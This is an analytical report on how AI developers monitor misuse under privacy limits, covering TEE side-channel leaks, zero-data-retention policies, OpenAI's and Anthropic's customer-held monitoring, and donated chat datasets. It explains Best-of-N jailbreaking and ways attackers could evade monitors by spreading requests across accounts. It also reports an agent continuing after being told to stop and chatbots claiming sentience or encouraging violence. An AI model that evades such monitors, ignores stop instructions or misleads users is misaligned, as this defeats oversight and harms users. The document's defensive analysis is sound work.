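*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method to reconstruct users' prompts to language models running in Intel's TEEs. A model first looks up each fragment of the text in a table, and the hypervisor can see which parts of the table the model accesses. The reconstructions averaged 94.2% similarity to the original prompts for Gemma 3 and 91.5% for Llama 3.2. The lookup happens on the main processor, so moving the model to a protected graphics chip would not prevent this attack.

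Google's Recorder system uses AMD chips, and these techniques are specific to Intel, but Google plans to use Intel's TEEs for larger models. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) states that software inside the TEE can counter the attack. Hornetz and colleagues built a table that looks the same to the hypervisor whatever the text, and found the slowdown acceptable. AMD's *TDXRay* describes such leaks as known, documented and out of scope.

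Google expects the attacks to continue. In May 2026, Gascón and Raykova wrote in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* that researchers would find new leaks, and they introduced a second layer of protection. Phones encrypt their numbers so that the servers can add them up without decrypting any of them, and small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt the noisy total. Individual data then stays encrypted even inside the TEE. So far this works for sums, which suits SafetyCore's performance figures. Using it for the patient's note would require a model on her phone to choose the category, but Google moved that step to its servers partly because models small enough for phones are less capable.

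Despite these attacks, the hardware still gives users meaningful protection. A curious employee could not just open the patient's transcript, and a court that ordered Google to hand over the uploads would probably get files that Google can't decrypt. The protection is much weaker against a company determined to break into its own machines.

### What outsiders can check

The privacy-relevant server code, the language model and the configuration for Recorder are public, so an outsider can rebuild the programs and compare their fingerprints with those in the log. Lagzdin and Ramage invite people to do this but don't name anyone who has. The closest thing to an independent test is *SNPeek*, which found a leak, but it was partly Google's own work, since Albert Cheu, one of the system's main designers, co-wrote it.

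Each software update needs a new check. Every version of a program has its own fingerprint, which Google adds to the log. The phone checks that the fingerprint is in the log, but it can't check whether anyone has read the code. If Google released a version that leaked data, phones would probably accept it until somebody noticed. The log makes cheating easier to detect only if people keep inspecting new versions. OpenAI is exploring similar hardware for safety checks, and Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists software updates among the challenges.

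Outsiders also have to trust the chip maker. They can't inspect how AMD makes its chips or guards its root keys, and Cheu and colleagues assume the manufacturer does not collude with Google. Large customers sometimes examine the firmware. According to Google, two reviews of Intel's equivalent technology, one by Google and Intel and the other by Microsoft and Intel, both found vulnerabilities.

Outsiders can't check some of the system's guarantees. Attestation covers the servers but not the Recorder app, which has the patient's words in plain text before it encrypts them. The key service is also supposed to delete old decryption keys so that nobody can open expired uploads, but Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't verify that it enforces the time limit.

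## Finding misuse in records the business customer holds

Google's sealed system still stores the patient's encrypted voice note on Google's servers. Under customer-held monitoring, an arrangement OpenAI and Anthropic have designed for business customers, the customer keeps the prompts and responses, and the developer's software searches them for misuse. Both companies announced their versions in late summer 2026, during a dispute over whether businesses could use the strongest models under zero data retention (ZDR).

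### What zero data retention covers

Zero Data Retention (ZDR) covers less than its name suggests. OpenAI leaves an approved customer's prompts and responses out of its abuse monitoring logs and ignores any instruction from the customer's software to store a response for later. A weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps the text out of the logs but lets features store data. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), staff can't review ZDR customers' content, and the company doesn't train on it unless the customer agrees.

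These promises are about storage and people. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, written by a consultancy that reads AI contracts for its clients, points out that automated safety systems still process everything. There are also exceptions to the storage promise, which OpenAI lists in its documentation:

- The company keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report such material.
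- To handle repeated prompts faster, it may keep encrypted intermediate calculations on the machine that made them for up to 24 hours.
- It stores spoken answers for an hour so that a conversation can continue, and the results of background tasks for about 10 minutes so that the customer's software can collect them.
- Some features are not eligible at all, including saved conversations, agents hosted by OpenAI and batches of requests.
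- If the model sends data to another company's tool, that company's retention policy applies.

The hospital could lose the protection without noticing. Suppose its scheduling assistant sends each request separately, which ZDR covers. A programmer then switches it to saved conversations so that patients can return to a chat the next day. From then on, OpenAI stores those chats until the hospital deletes them, even though its account still has ZDR turned on.

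OpenAI also reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer, after telling the customer in writing. Under one alternative, Private Retention, it keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under another, Safety Retention, it may keep content that its classifiers flag, and staff may read that content. OpenAI limits Safety Retention to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

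Anthropic has made zero data retention unavailable by default for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for eligible customers. The company may change or withdraw the exemption for reasons that include misuse.

### What a check on single requests misses

Developers already check zero-data-retention (ZDR) traffic for misuse. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes classifiers added with GPT-5 to stop people from obtaining hazardous information. These checks are compatible with ZDR because they can classify each request as it arrives without storing it.

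Best-of-N jailbreaking exploits this lack of memory. Suppose each rewording of a forbidden prompt has a 1% chance of getting through. An attacker who sends 300 rewordings then has about a 95% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The classifier blocks about 99% of the requests and classifies the rest as harmless, but anyone who saw all 300 together would recognize the attack.

This example is a weaker argument for keeping text than it seems. Anthropic keeps its safety classifiers' results even under ZDR, so it could count how often an account triggers them and suspend the account after the tenth attempt. Counting would not be enough if the attacker spread the rewordings over many accounts, or if the model refused the failed attempts and no classifier flagged them.

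Stolen credentials are harder to detect. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse attempts involved credentials stolen from business customers. If a thief finds the hospital's API key in a carelessly published file, the thief's requests appear to come from the hospital. A request for code that searches a network for weak passwords could come from the hospital's IT department. It looks suspicious only when compared with the hospital's usual traffic, which consists of patients rescheduling scans. Metadata would also help, because a burst of requests at three in the morning is unusual whatever they contain, but a careful thief could send requests only during office hours.

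The best argument for keeping content is that an attack can consist of requests that are each innocent on their own. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. Classifiers flag none of these requests, so there are no flags to count. In another example from OpenAI, the user does nothing wrong, but an AI agent keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. The agent's later actions may look normal to software that has no record of the instruction.

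A system can't detect behaviour over time unless it stores something, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). It could store a score, a summary or the full text, which expose the customer to very different degrees. Anthropic argues that detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time". In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say how many attacks it has caught this way that single checks and counters would have missed, so outsiders can't tell how much storing the full text adds.

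### The dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on every platform that offered them. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while only approved partners can use Mythos. A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn on retention for part of its account before using either model. On Microsoft's cloud, it had to create a separate subscription.

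By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access.

Many businesses still refused. Customers told Anthropic that many of them work under rules about who may see legally privileged material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and that adding another company that stores their data means notifying all their own customers and changing contracts. These reasons are more convincing than the one in CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, which reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data broke privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That overstates the law, since the GDPR lets a processor store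 personal data under a suitable contract.

Some of the data at stake was not personal. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it would have had to expose those questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The same article cites an August risk report in which Anthropic acknowledged that customers used to ZDR would dislike the rule and that the company might lose business if its rivals didn't adopt a similar one.

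OpenAI instead announced on 19 August that it would continue to offer ZDR for its most capable models. It told customers it had heard them "loud and clear" and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system it was testing with early customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies. Bloomberg reported the day after OpenAI's announcement that Anthropic was preparing to soften its rule.

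Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. The company said more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important, had helped develop it. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

This concession makes the June rule look less necessary than Anthropic had suggested. If Anthropic could let selected businesses use these models for months without retaining any text, it presumably judged that the risk from them was small or that losing them would be expensive. But the exemption is narrower than ordinary ZDR. Anthropic offers it for customers' own internal applications, whose users, such as a bank's analysts, are probably less of a threat than the anonymous users of a public app. Only some makers of products built on Claude may pass the exemption on to their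 own business customers.

The two companies don't seem to disagree much about how dangerous their models are. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its own risk framework. It offers zero data retention (ZDR) for that model to eligible API customers, subject to approval.

### A stolen key in each system

Suppose the hospital has ZDR with PSP, and the thief uses its key for two weeks to prepare an attack on another company. Convective describes the process, drawing on OpenAI's guide for programmers.

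OpenAI's model answers each request, and a classifier checks the exchange. If the classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the hospital's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft. The record expires after 30 days, and the hospital must not set its storage to delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

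Automated systems can then examine related exchanges together. If they find signs of an attack, the hospital receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only a category and a severity. OpenAI uses these to decide whether to act against the account. The hospital can investigate the alert using its own records, and can choose to send OpenAI some of the text to appeal or explain.

With EFS, automated systems would analyse a rolling window of the hospital's traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. Anthropic sends the resulting flags to the customer, whose staff handle them. Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a hospital could choose the first without getting the other two.

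| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | In the customer's storage, or encrypted in OpenAI's | In the customer's cloud account, if it chooses this |
| Which text the system keeps | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a rule samples | A rolling window of traffic |
| Who controls the keys | The customer, in the August design | The customer, if it chooses this |
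| Who reads the text | OpenAI's software | Anthropic's software, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| What the developer's staff learn | Category and severity | Not stated in the announcement |
| Who investigates | The customer | The customer |
| What happens on appeal | The customer may send evidence | Not stated in the announcement |

In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, whereas OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. EFS largely ended that difference, because Anthropic now leaves the case with the customer too. Anthropic's announcement gives even less detail than OpenAI's about what the developer receives.

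A larger difference is how much text each system keeps. Suppose the thief's attack takes 50 requests that each look harmless, so no classifier refers any of them. Software needs a record of at least two to detect a connection. If OpenAI's rule sampled 1 exchange in 100, the chance of recording at least two of the 50 would be about 9%. At 1 in 10, it would be about 97%. (Both rates are invented.) If a classifier referred nothing until the fortieth request, most of the first 39 would already be gone.

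Anthropic's rolling window seems better suited to such an attack, because it should contain all 50 requests. But it also requires the hospital to store every patient's messages and protect them from intruders. PSP stores much less, but misses more of the attacks it was built to detect.

Reports differ on how long the window is. The Stack reported that customers would store data under their own retention policies, while *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says the 30-day requirement remains. A fixed period seems more likely, since a customer could otherwise delete everything after a day, leaving few records in which to find misuse. Even 30 days of records would not expose an attacker who spread the work over several months.

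Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but a customer that stores the data in its own cloud account pays the cloud company for storage and for each time the data is read or moved. The customer also has to handle the alerts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* tells security managers that they now have to staff the alert queue. Goldman Sachs, whose security chief belongs to one of the groups that Anthropic consulted, has staff for this. A small hospital may have only one person, who handles security along with other IT work.

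### What customers could use by December 2026

OpenAI's system is further along. OpenAI began rolling it out in phases to API customers on 22 September, according to Convective. By late November, OpenAI listed ZDR with PSP among its data controls, and its documentation referred customers to an implementation guide and a technical white paper. Customers must first set up their own storage and meet other technical requirements.

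The other version, with storage at OpenAI, has changed since the preview. In August OpenAI presented it as an option for customers, with keys they would control. The November documentation describes Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", as something OpenAI can require of a particular customer for a particular model. Hospitals that have signed OpenAI's health-data agreement can use it for patient information on eligible services. After a written notice, OpenAI could therefore keep 30 days of logs from a hospital that had signed up for ZDR, though normally no person would read them.

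Anthropic had published mostly plans for EFS. Its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the page where businesses request access, says that the system is rolling out to eligible customers in phases and that Anthropic aims to make it broadly available in the fall. Requesting access doesn't guarantee it. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it extended the temporary ZDR offer to that model, which suggests that many customers were still waiting for EFS.

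In early November, customer-owned storage and customer-managed keys were still only planned for Amazon's Bedrock service. AWS gave customers who were eligible for EFS full zero data retention until 31 December 2026. Under its terms, AWS will then keep all their traffic to the covered models for up to 30 days. Bedrock customers who expected to keep the text in their own storage therefore depend on Anthropic and Amazon finishing the work by that date.

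Neither system affects people who use the ordinary chat apps. Anthropic already kept those conversations, and The Next Web notes that ZDR never applied to OpenAI's consumer plans.

### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending alerts to the customer works well if the customer is the victim. The hospital wants to know that somebody has stolen its key, and it can cancel the key within minutes. It also has good reason to act on an alert about a clerk who uses the assistant to write fraudulent invoices. It has less reason to act if an employee's misconduct benefits the hospital, for example by spying on a competitor.

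If the customer itself is the attacker, the alert is useless to anyone else and may do harm. A full alert shows which activity the software noticed, so the attacker could change tactics, try again and see whether another alert arrives.

OpenAI has some protection against this, because it receives the category and severity whatever the customer does, and it can suspend an account on that basis. But a security firm that tests its clients' networks with their permission could produce the same label, "cyberattack, high severity", as a criminal gang. If OpenAI asks for an explanation, the security firm will send its contract with the client, and the gang will send a few harmless exchanges or a forged contract. OpenAI should at least be able to see from its index that other records exist and ask for those too, but the gang controls the storage and could claim to have lost them.

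OpenAI could then switch the customer to Safety Retention and have staff read what its classifiers flag. This is probably the most important safeguard in the arrangement, but the rules require advance written notice to the customer. A dishonest customer would therefore know when to stop, and OpenAI would see only what came afterwards.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Anthropic stresses in its announcement that flags go directly to the customer and that no Anthropic employee needs to review them. It also says that its usage policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to customers with the temporary ZDR exemption. Presumably they will also apply under EFS. But real-time classifiers assess requests as they arrive, and EFS exists because they miss some patterns. If only the customer learns of such a pattern, Anthropic cannot act on it.

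Both companies rely on approving customers beforehand. A criminal gang is unlikely to pass as a large bank, and an attacker who can't get approval has to use an ordinary account, where the developer keeps logs that its staff may read. The risk of a malicious customer therefore seems small among the banks and insurers that shaped EFS, and a stolen key is the more realistic danger.

The risk will grow as the systems reach more companies. Anthropic is working to support products that other businesses have built on Claude, which adds another party between Anthropic and the user. If a software company sells a Claude-based assistant to a thousand firms and one of them misuses it, the alert might go to the software company, which may know little about that firm, or to the firm itself. OpenAI's safety identifiers could help the software company find the right user if it attached them to its requests.

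### Attacks spread over several customers

A thief with API keys from ten companies could send five requests through each company's account. Each company's storage would then contain a tenth of the attack, encrypted with that company's own encryption keys, and no company's records would be enough to reveal the attack.

Anthropic describes detection across "time and accounts", and OpenAI mentions people who coordinate across accounts. Both descriptions fit several accounts that belong to one customer. Neither announcement describes a search across several customers, which would be much harder because the developer's software would have to open the records of all ten companies and compare them in one place. A bank that insisted on keeping its logs in its own environment would probably object, even if no person saw the logs.

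The developer could compare something less revealing than the text. For example, OpenAI might notice that ten customers produced the same category of alert in one night. That would be a clue, but it would appear only if each fragment was serious enough to cause an alert, which the thief is trying to avoid. Software could also turn each exchange into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, as Clio does with summaries, and send only those numbers to the developer. Similar requests would have similar numbers, whichever customer they came from. However, these lists can reveal a good deal about the original text, and customers might reasonably regard them as a copy of their data in another form.

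When business customers hold the records, developers lose some of their ability to compare activity across many organisations, which is their one advantage over deployers. For example, Anthropic found a spam network in its consumer app. If the spammers had instead worked through 50 business customers with separate storage, each customer would have seen only some unremarkable web articles and had no reason to complain.

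How much this gap matters depends on which accounts attackers use. Someone who wants many accounts can open free ones more easily than break into 50 banks, and the developer can still compare the free accounts. The gap is most serious for state-sponsored groups, which are good at stealing credentials and are among the threats Anthropic cites to justify retention.

### Who can confirm that staff see nothing

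Software has to decrypt the records to search them, so encryption doesn't stop it from reading them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees can't see the data from a promise that the company's systems can't. CX Today quotes Anthropic's claim that EFS gives "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". That claim is too strong, because EFS leaves a searchable record of ordinary traffic that someone could misuse, and zero data retention doesn't.

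Customers can check some of this for themselves. If the records are in the hospital's cloud account under the hospital's keys, the hospital can log every time a person or program opens them. The logs would show when and how often the software opened a record, but not what it did with the text or whether it sent back more than a category and a severity. The hospital could also end the software's access by withdrawing its own key because, according to Convective, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt a record when customer-managed keys are on.

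How much the hospital must trust Anthropic depends on where the software runs. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described the monitoring as "done via automated systems we provide to you", which could mean that customers run it on their own machines. In that case, the hospital could block all outgoing traffic except the alerts and inspect those. If the software runs at Anthropic, the hospital has to send the text there for each search and trust Anthropic to handle it properly.

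Controlling the stored records also doesn't protect the patient's message while the model is processing it. A dishonest developer could copy the message then, without touching the hospital's storage, so even perfect control of the keys can't prove that nobody else has a copy. Ordinary ZDR has the same weakness, and customer-held monitoring doesn't make it worse.

The hospital could test for cheating by planting an invented web address in a prompt and watching for visits. A visit from an unknown computer would be strong evidence that someone or something had opened the text, but a lack of visits would prove very little, because a person can read an address without clicking on it.

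Trusted execution environments with remote attestation offer a better check, since they could show customers which program handles the text. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that these technologies can provide stronger, more auditable guarantees than policy alone, but lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Gogia considers the architecture entirely feasible but thinks verification is the hard part.

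In early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. OpenAI has since published its white paper, but a company's own description of its system can't replace an audit. Until an independent auditor examines the software, customers have a contract, their own access logs and the knowledge that the developer would lose a lot of business if it were proven to have lied. That may be enough for many companies, since they trust cloud providers with their data on similar terms.

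Customer-held records could also be sought in lawsuits. OpenAI said that the order to preserve chat logs in the New York Times case didn't affect ZDR customers, because it had never kept their data. But if the hospital keeps records, a court could probably order it to produce them in a lawsuit against the hospital. Neither company has said whether someone who sued the developer could obtain them too. It is also unclear whether the "unless required by applicable law" exception in OpenAI's Private Retention refers only to images of child abuse or also covers court orders. If it covers court orders, OpenAI would need some way to make the logs readable.

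### What a category and a severity can teach

Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI used 10 categories and four levels of severity. Each alert would then be one of 40 possible messages. OpenAI could use it to decide whether to suspend an account or call the customer, but not to learn how the attack worked. If the thief had found a new way to hide malicious code inside appointment data, OpenAI would receive the same label as for a well-known trick.

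The software has no category for a type of misuse that nobody has thought of, so it may put it in the nearest one or raise no alert. The fixed topic lists in OpenAI's usage studies have the same weakness, but researchers there can at least see that a topic has grown and refine the classifier. If safety signals show an increase in "fraud, medium severity", the cause could be a new kind of fraud, more of the old kind or a change in the software, and the developer can't look at examples to find out which.

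The developer also gets distorted feedback on its mistakes. Customers have good reason to appeal when a false alarm threatens their access, and they may send text to prove their innocence. They have little reason to write in when an alert was correct, and they may never know when the software misses an attack. Over time, OpenAI would learn much more about false alarms than about missed attacks, and it might make the software less sensitive as a result.

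The problem is different when the fault lies in the model, for example if the hospital's assistant keeps moving appointments after a nurse has told it to stop. Nobody needs to be banned, but OpenAI would need to see the sequence of instructions and actions to correct the model. A signal that an agent exceeded its authority would show only that such a sequence exists. The hospital has the full record, but it has no banned account to restore, so it gains little from spending an afternoon removing patients' names and sending the rest to OpenAI.

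Gogia describes PSP as privacy-preserving misuse detection and says it isn't a forensic record, which OpenAI never claimed it was. A developer can use it to learn that a known kind of misuse is happening at a particular customer, which ordinary ZDR didn't allow for attacks spread over time. The developer still depends on customers to notice unknown kinds of misuse, realise they are new and decide to share the details.

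## Conversations, surveys and usage figures given voluntarily

A developer that can't see a conversation can ask the user about it. Users can share a chat or answer questions about things that logs don't contain, such as whether a patient had her scan on time. Those who agree are never a random sample, though, and their chats often describe other people who had no say in whether they were shared.

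### Feedback buttons and sharing settings

The least a developer can ask of users is to press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If the patient presses thumbs-down in her chat app, the developer learns that an answer disappointed her, which the transcript may not show. Christakis found that some providers also take the whole conversation as training material.

Ratings mostly reveal faults that users notice. A patient who gets a friendly but wrong answer about fasting before a scan may well press thumbs-up, and someone planning a fraud has no reason to rate the answer at all. Any ratings given in the hospital's own assistant go to the hospital, and the developer sees them only if the hospital passes them on.

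A setting that lets the developer use all of a person's chats gives a better picture of ordinary use, because it includes the dull chats. It still leaves out everyone who refuses, and it doesn't show what happened after a chat ended.

### Free chatbots in exchange for transcripts

Researchers built the first large public collections by giving people free access to a chatbot. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the website Hugging Face. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm their choice. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected about 1.04 million conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 IP addresses. LMSYS-Chat-1M is about the same size. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), it contains conversations with 25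 models, collected through a demonstration of the Vicuna model and through Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models, but it includes little information about the users.

With the full text, outsiders could study misuse directly. Zhao and colleagues found that many people who tried to get around the models' safeguards had copied their prompts from the internet. One such prompt appeared 3,903 times, from 211 users, and moderation software flagged 62% of the chatbot's replies to it. Any developer could test the same wording on its own model, which it couldn't do with an alert containing only a category and severity.

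WildChat is a poor guide to ordinary use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared a later version of WildChat with the chats of about 12,000 randomly chosen users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and found that WildChat's users behaved most like Copilot's heaviest users. Requests to generate text grew from 23% to 55% of WildChat conversations over the period studied, but only from 6% to 12% on Copilot. Later WildChat data also contained large bursts of prompts built from the same template, which probably came from software. Free, anonymous access to a paid model is bound to attract unusual users, and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that their anonymity makes it impossible to say whom they represent.

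### Histories donated afterwards

People may also write differently when they know researchers will publish their chats. Newer studies avoid this by asking people for conversations they have already had. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For ChatGPT, the copy includes the conversations, their dates, the models used and the user's ratings of replies.

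Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paid each of them $5 for their conversations. Half lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally gives them no such right, so this kind of research partly depends on OpenAI offering the download to everyone. The researchers compared the donors with 300 of WildChat's most regular users:

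| | WildChat's regular users | Donors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 125,495 | 138,231 |
| Average exchanges per conversation | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| Average length of a conversation | 0.4 hours | 16.6 hours |
| Average period of activity | 333 days | 714 days |

Some of the gap may arise because people knew they were being recorded. Another likely reason is that ChatGPT saves chats so people can return to them, whereas WildChat's visitors had no accounts.

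The long histories show how habits develop. The share of donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. The share of conversations in which the user followed a suggestion from the model grew from 11% to almost half. GPT-4o labeled the conversations, so the exact figures may be somewhat inaccurate.

Donors needed at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded anyone who had tried ChatGPT and given up. Only four donors were 65 or older. Many people also refuse or drop out. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), only 767 of 2,884 participants finished and donated their histories.

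*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) measured some of this selection by comparing 237 people who donated their chats from Character.AI, a companion app, with participants who did not. Donors had used the app for longer, confided more in it and were more often single. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate, as were the most intensive users. The researchers adjusted their results for these differences but could not adjust for anything they had not measured. Researchers cannot use a survey to identify people who withheld their chats because they contained evidence of a crime, so donations are a bad way to look for deliberate misuse.

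### When the user is the one harmed

Donation works much better when the user has been harmed and wants someone to know. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is based on the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Users or their relatives supplied the logs, some through a support organisation. Journalists had already investigated several of the cases and confirmed the events.

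The researchers therefore knew that one person had died by suicide and that others had damaged their relationships and careers, which a company reading the same 391,562 messages might not have known. In the logs, chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21% of their messages. When users revealed violent thoughts, chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

A study of nineteen people can't show how common such harm is. This one had no official diagnoses and no comparison group of people whose similar chats ended well, and it excluded non-English logs. But it gives developers specific patterns to look for in their own, far larger records. Moore and colleagues published their labelling tool for this purpose, though they recommend using it only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to check, because it produces many false positives.

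### Surveys and interviews run by a model

Most users have nothing dramatic to report, so a company has to ask them how they use its models. In December 2025, Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts research interviews (Anthropic, 2025). Claude drafts questions from a list of research goals, and staff edit them. Claude then interviews each participant for 10 to 15 minutes, asks follow-up questions based on their answers, and helps researchers analyse the transcripts.

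In the first test, with 1,250 professionals, 65% said that AI mainly worked with them on tasks and 35% that it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's usage data, the split was much more even, at 47% and 49% respectively. The professionals came from crowdwork sites, so they may differ from Claude's usual users. They may also revise Claude's work after the chat ends, which would make their use look more automated in the logs than it is. Or they may have described how they would like to work. The figures can't show which explanation is right because they come from different groups of people.

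With the same announcement, Anthropic opened the interviews to users of personal Claude.ai accounts for a week, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it. An American freelancer credited Claude with leading to a correct diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. A log might contain the symptoms, but probably not the doctors' later conclusion. These are people's own accounts, though, and a patient can find a wrong diagnosis as convincing as a right one.

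The participants were active users who had already found Claude worth using, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries. The open format also left gaps in the data. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), 42% gave no clear indication of how AI had affected their productivity, and Claude had to infer people's jobs from passing remarks.

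Anthropic now also runs a monthly survey of randomly selected users (Anthropic, 2026). Random invitations help make the sample representative, but people still choose whether to answer. Among respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their sessions, only 12% were women. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

The interviews also leave out business deployments, because Anthropic doesn't offer the interviewer in its business products or its API. The hospital's patients would never see an invitation. For Anthropic to learn from them, the hospital would have to ask them about their scans itself and then choose to share the answers.

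### Whether people know what they agree to

WildChat's two consent screens were clearer than most privacy policies, but visitors still had to predict what strangers might do with the text years later. The software that removed names and phone numbers didn't catch everything, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) reported that the published data contained deeply personal disclosures. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) linked chats from different internet addresses that seemed to belong to the same person. WildChat's creators have removed some users' data at their request but can't delete copies that others have downloaded.

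Donors also can't easily judge what a long chat history reveals. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, used ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that a model had flagged for stating traits such as the writer's age or gender, then had an open-weight model guess those traits from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It misclassified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical subjects with men. Donors could therefore lose some privacy or be mislabelled, and a consent form that only says identifying details will be removed would not warn them of either risk.

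The most troubling example involves the 767 donors in *AI-Assisted Submissions*. Researchers later invited them to a second study, which linked their donated ChatGPT histories to records of paid research tasks to find out who had used AI to complete them. The researchers didn't mention in the invitation that they had selected people because of their earlier donation, and they didn't specifically name the linkage in the new consent form. Even if the donors had agreed to further research in general, they would surely have wanted to know about this use, since it could reveal that they had broken the rules of a site that paid them.

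Anthropic told interview participants that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. According to its help page, it may also use the answers to improve its models, keep them for up to five years and have its safety team read any that break its rules. Someone who accepted an invitation to a research interview might not expect all of that. The monthly survey handles quotations better, because Anthropic publishes them only from people who opt in.

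### People who appear in someone else's chat

A patient who donates her chat history might also reveal her sister's diagnosis or a complaint about a named nurse. In the histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, 12.8% of exchanges contained information about family or friends. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) found that ChatGPT users commonly disclosed other people's details when asking for help with tasks involving friends, colleagues or clients.

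*An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) describes the same problem with email. Alice and Bob let their provider analyse their messages, but Alice writes to Bob about Carol, who hasn't agreed to this. The EU's data protection supervisor recommended a rule that processing based on users' consent must not harm the rights of people like Carol. *Who are you?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from contextual integrity, arguing that sending a message in a private channel is not consent to its use elsewhere.

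Asking Carol for permission is rarely practical, and it would reveal that Alice had been discussing her. Alice's consent can therefore justify studying what she wrote about herself, but the researcher needs another legal basis for studying the information about Carol. The researcher can at least reduce the harm. *The Rise of AI Companions*, for example, let donors review and redact their chats on their own computers before uploading them.

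### Models that run on other people's machines

All these methods need some contact with the user, which the developer doesn't have if the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own servers.

The developer can still count downloads, but these don't reliably measure use. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, counts requests for certain files, so a test server that fetches a model afresh 200 times a day can add 200 downloads daily, while a hospital that downloads it once and uses it for 10,000 patients adds one. Some developers require a name and organisation before download, but this identifies only the first recipient, who can pass the files on.

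Developers can learn more about purpose from adapted versions of a model. People who retrain a model often publish the result on the same site and name the original. A developer can find versions for medical notes, or versions whose makers advertise that they have removed the safeguards. The latter are direct evidence that some people want the model without safeguards. But a published version may have no users, and a criminal group has good reason to keep its version private.

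The best usage figures come from intermediaries that pass requests to many models. For its *State of AI* study, OpenRouter sent up to the first 1,000 characters of each sampled prompt to a Google service that assigns topics. The researchers grouped the topics into broader categories such as programming and role-play. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the text passing through OpenRouter, and more than half of that text was role-play.

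Developers can learn little about risk from these labels. "Role-play" could cover a fantasy game, a lonely person's companion or an attempt to extract forbidden instructions by presenting them as fiction. The 1,000-character limit is a particular problem for business products, because their requests often begin with the deployer's standing instructions. If the hospital's assistant used OpenRouter, the classifier might process only the rules for booking appointments and not the patient's message. The study also measured usage by the amount of text, so one programmer who submits long files can count for more than hundreds of people with short questions.

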